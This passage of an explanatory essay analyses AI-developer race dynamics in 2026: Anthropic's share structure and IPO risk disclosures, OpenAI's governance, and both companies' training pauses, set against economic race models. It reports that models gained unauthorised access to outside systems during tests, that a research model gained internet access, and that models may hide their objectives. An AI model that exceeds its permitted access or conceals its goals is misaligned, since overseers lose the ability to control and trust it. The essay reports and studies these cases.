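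Those who expect competition to override caution reply that a careful organisation can lose to a careless one, as in Carlsmith's example of the clever chimpanzees. In *AI 2027*, the first organisation to rely on a powerful AI is its developer, so the developer has no cautious customer to persuade.

The two sides may be describing different users. A bank that relies on a faulty model loses its own money, so it has good reason to wait. A developer that automates its research gets most of the benefit of moving faster, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

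## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: share offerings, pauses and rivals

Where customers can't restrain a developer, its caution depends largely on the people who own and run it. Anthropic described its owners and leaders on 26 October 2026 in a registration statement, the document that an American company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. The conduct of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI that year provides a rough test of the race models, because both companies halted or delayed some of their training although no law required it.

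### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. In the launch example with no rival, directors who counted only the shareholders would accept up to a 1% chance of catastrophe, while directors who counted everyone equally would accept up to 0.05%. The duty to balance these interests does not specify where between those two limits the directors should set theirs.

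Five classes of share separate votes from money, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
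| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They choose most of the directors, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that they don't manage the company or set its strategy. The founders' special share decides who fills the other board seats. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if the founders' holding company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

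Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together. He regards the trustees as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Public shareholders therefore can't vote to make Anthropic go faster. But they can sell their shares, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock.

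Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The size of the stake matters if a founder cares about more than money. In the launch example, a 1.4% stake gains $70 million from a launch and loses $7 billion in a catastrophe. If the founder also counts a catastrophe as a personal loss worth $10 billion, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.4%. If the founder then gives away 80% of the shares and no longer counts their value, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A personal wish to be first would also matter more with a smaller stake, but it would raise the threshold.

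### What Anthropic told investors

In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model gained administrator rights, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

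Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the less familiar danger that a misaligned model could undermine Anthropic's own work, since its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives. It also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe, which agrees with Trout's estimates.

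Two of the warnings closely match the race models. Anthropic says that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). This is a mild version of the shared hazard in Gan's model, where one developer's catastrophe ruins all three. Anthropic also says that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that it could lose customers and its competitive position as a result. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes this as a business trade-off in safety decisions.

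From the full text, Mowshowitz draws the stronger conclusion that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow its research only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. The company has committed about $750 billion to computing, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. These commitments make a slump in sales more costly, but they matter less for a pause in training, because Anthropic can move computers from training to serving customers.

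A prospectus is more reliable evidence of share classes and payment obligations, which bind the company, than of its leaders' views on risk or their plans to delay releases. Investors can sue over a false statement or a missing material fact, and an extra warning does the company little harm, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. The length of the list is therefore no evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a catastrophe is, and "we may delay a release" does not commit the company to delaying one.

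Companies also write a prospectus to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal business in its prospectus, and so played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus counts harm to other people only where it might cost shareholders money. Such a document would leave out most of the externality in the launch example. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second statement for the public, covering, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

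Despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price when they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at a record $81.3 billion.

### OpenAI's owners

OpenAI also planned to sell shares to the public but has delayed its offering. As at Anthropic, a body without a profit motive chooses the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints them and can remove them. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

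On paper, OpenAI's duty is stricter than Anthropic's. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. But the Foundation and the company had almost the same directors when the arrangement began, so the Foundation was hardly an independent check.

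OpenAI's history also shows that formal control can mean little in practice. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. Microsoft had no vote, but it had money and could offer jobs, and many of the employees owned a stake whose value depended on OpenAI's survival. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they replaced its directors over a safety dispute.

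Open Philanthropy, a funder that later employed Carlsmith, tried to influence OpenAI from inside. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. The grant shows that a philanthropist can cheaply buy a say in a developer's decisions while the developer is small. It is much less clear whether this made OpenAI more careful. By the time Karnofsky left the board in 2021, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for far larger sums.

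Funders can have personal as well as financial ties to developers. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where she is president and he is chief executive.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, said its safety rules would implicitly require the company to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued.

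That month Anthropic also refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the autumn, Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court.

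On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

The calls for a general slowdown came in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that progress had become so fast since the summer that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities while safety work caught up. Altman publicly agreed the same day, as did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of their companies, had already dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

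On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, but each may decide to do so independently. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

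Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.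 Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both claims can be true because smaller-scale research continues during the delay and researchers can keep using existing models. Anthropic might therefore start one training run six weeks late and lose very little algorithmic progress.

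The waiting period could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the hazard by about 8% a month, so 37 extra days would lower it by about 10%, and three extra days by less than 1%. Neither figure includes the risk from spending longer with dangerous systems.

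The delay may do little for safety, but it also does little harm to Anthropic's position in the race. In Gan's main scenario, a developer's chance of commercial leadership would fall from 33% to about 31% if it arrived six weeks after two otherwise equal rivals, and by less than 0.2 percentage points if it arrived three days late. The developer might still lose sales if its next product came out six weeks late.

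Investors did not appear to mind. The shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before, but they rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That added more than $100 billion to the value of a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion. Amodei published his proposals for regulation at the same time, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of rules that would also bind rivals, or to other news that day.

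### What the race models explain

The February decision fits the race models well. Kaplan's explanation to TIME resembles Gan's finding that a developer loses a lot if it slows down while its rivals keep racing.

The September calls also fit Gan's model, although they look like the opposite of racing, because its developers all gain if they wait together. A purely self-interested chief executive would therefore ask for a common slowdown and keep developing until it began. A leading company has another reason to ask, since a limit on everyone's speed could protect its position. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks the proposal works as a barrier to competitors and that Anthropic uses talk of existential risk as marketing. The lawsuit makes a private agreement riskier for the companies, which gives them another reason to want the government to impose the limit.

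OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better than one in which developers choose their pace once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other, and the leader may slow down when the hazard is high. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total. A rival that knew about them could slow down for a while with less risk of falling behind, so Anthropic's delay may partly be a response to them. But Amodei doesn't give this as a reason, and three events are too few to distinguish a response from a coincidence.

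Incidents are the simplest explanation for OpenAI's September pause. A company that discovers a flaw in its containment has reason to fix it even if it cares only about its own losses, and OpenAI resumed once it had changed its procedures. Incidents explain Anthropic's delay less well, since Amodei denies that there was an incident, but the company had recently told investors about the four models that broke into outside systems.

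Regulation may have mattered more for Anthropic. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A company that expects more government intervention can restrain itself to prevent harsher rules or to influence the rules that are adopted. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord in September. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) found it suspicious that the delay ends in January, around the time the new Congress sits.

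A reputational motive is harder to separate from sincere concern, because a company that sells itself as careful would want to be seen being careful. Another reader of the same post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders could settle this if Anthropic's embedded evaluators published a comparison of how it used its computers from November to January and how it used them at the same stage of earlier models.

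The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about something besides profit, since their refusal lost Anthropic a large customer and made a powerful enemy. But the dispute was about how a government might use AI, and a company can refuse to help with surveillance while racing to build a more capable model. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If he believes this, he has a strong personal reason for caution, but he may also believe that the danger would be greater if someone else built more capable AI first.

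### Rushed or reluctant

The best way to make a developer safer depends on why it isn't safer already. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, distinguishes a reasonable developer in a hurry from one that takes only the precautions that limited pressure for safety forces on it. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, described an extreme case of the second kind in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). In it, about ten worried employees have to put whatever precautions they can in place, with few resources and little support from the rest of the company.

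Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each precaution takes two weeks and removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The reluctant developer accepts at most two weeks of delay, so it takes one precaution, which leaves a risk of 8%. The rushed developer wants to minimise the total risk, but thinks each week of delay adds half a percentage point to the chance that a careless rival causes a catastrophe first. It therefore adds precautions as long as each removes more than one percentage point of risk. It takes four, which delays it by eight weeks and reduces its own risk to 4.1%.

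Researchers then find a way to complete each precaution in one week. The reluctant developer takes two precautions, and its risk falls to 6.4%. The rushed developer takes seven, waits seven weeks and lowers its risk to 2.1%. Faster precautions therefore reduce risk in both cases. But if critics had demanded one particular precaution from the reluctant developer, it would still take only that one, so it would finish a week earlier with its risk still at 8%.

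Other remedies affect only one of the two developers. If an agreement slowed the careless rivals, so that each week of delay added only a quarter of a point, the rushed developer would take seven precautions even if each took two weeks, while the reluctant developer would still take one. Extra pressure from employees, customers or regulators would lead the reluctant developer to take more precautions, but it wouldn't change the rushed developer's choice, since that developer is already doing what it thinks best.

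The two kinds of developer would also disagree about a single precaution that halved the 10% risk but took six weeks. The rushed developer would accept it, since it removes five percentage points of risk and adds three, while the reluctant developer would refuse it. Anthropic's six-week delay resembles the rushed developer's choice, but a reluctant developer could have made it too if it really sets the company back by only 2 or 3 days.

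OpenAI's September pause doesn't separate them either, because an incident raises both a company's own estimate of the danger and the outside pressure on it. A large company also contains both kinds of people. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, publicly agreed with him and stayed.

### The critics and the companies

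On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, an Anthropic rival, but that doesn't affect whether the charge is true.

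Critics found the November announcement too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the September proposal to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He compares the 14-day wait to slowing only to 85. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the announcement as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

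Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He argues that Anthropic makes its competitors safer through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI points to its new containment rules and to a requirement that staff review the evidence for a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

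In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' practices. But CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which in Gan's model would lower the hazard only slightly.

The disagreement depends partly on whether Anthropic speeds up everyone else. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggests that AI might have an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic developed it quickly, and only 60% if another company did. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67% if it stays in the race and 60% if it stops. But if its presence speeds up the whole field enough to cut both of the reader's figures by ten percentage points, the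 chance if it stays falls to about 57%, and stopping would be better. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but neither he nor his critics have measured by how much.
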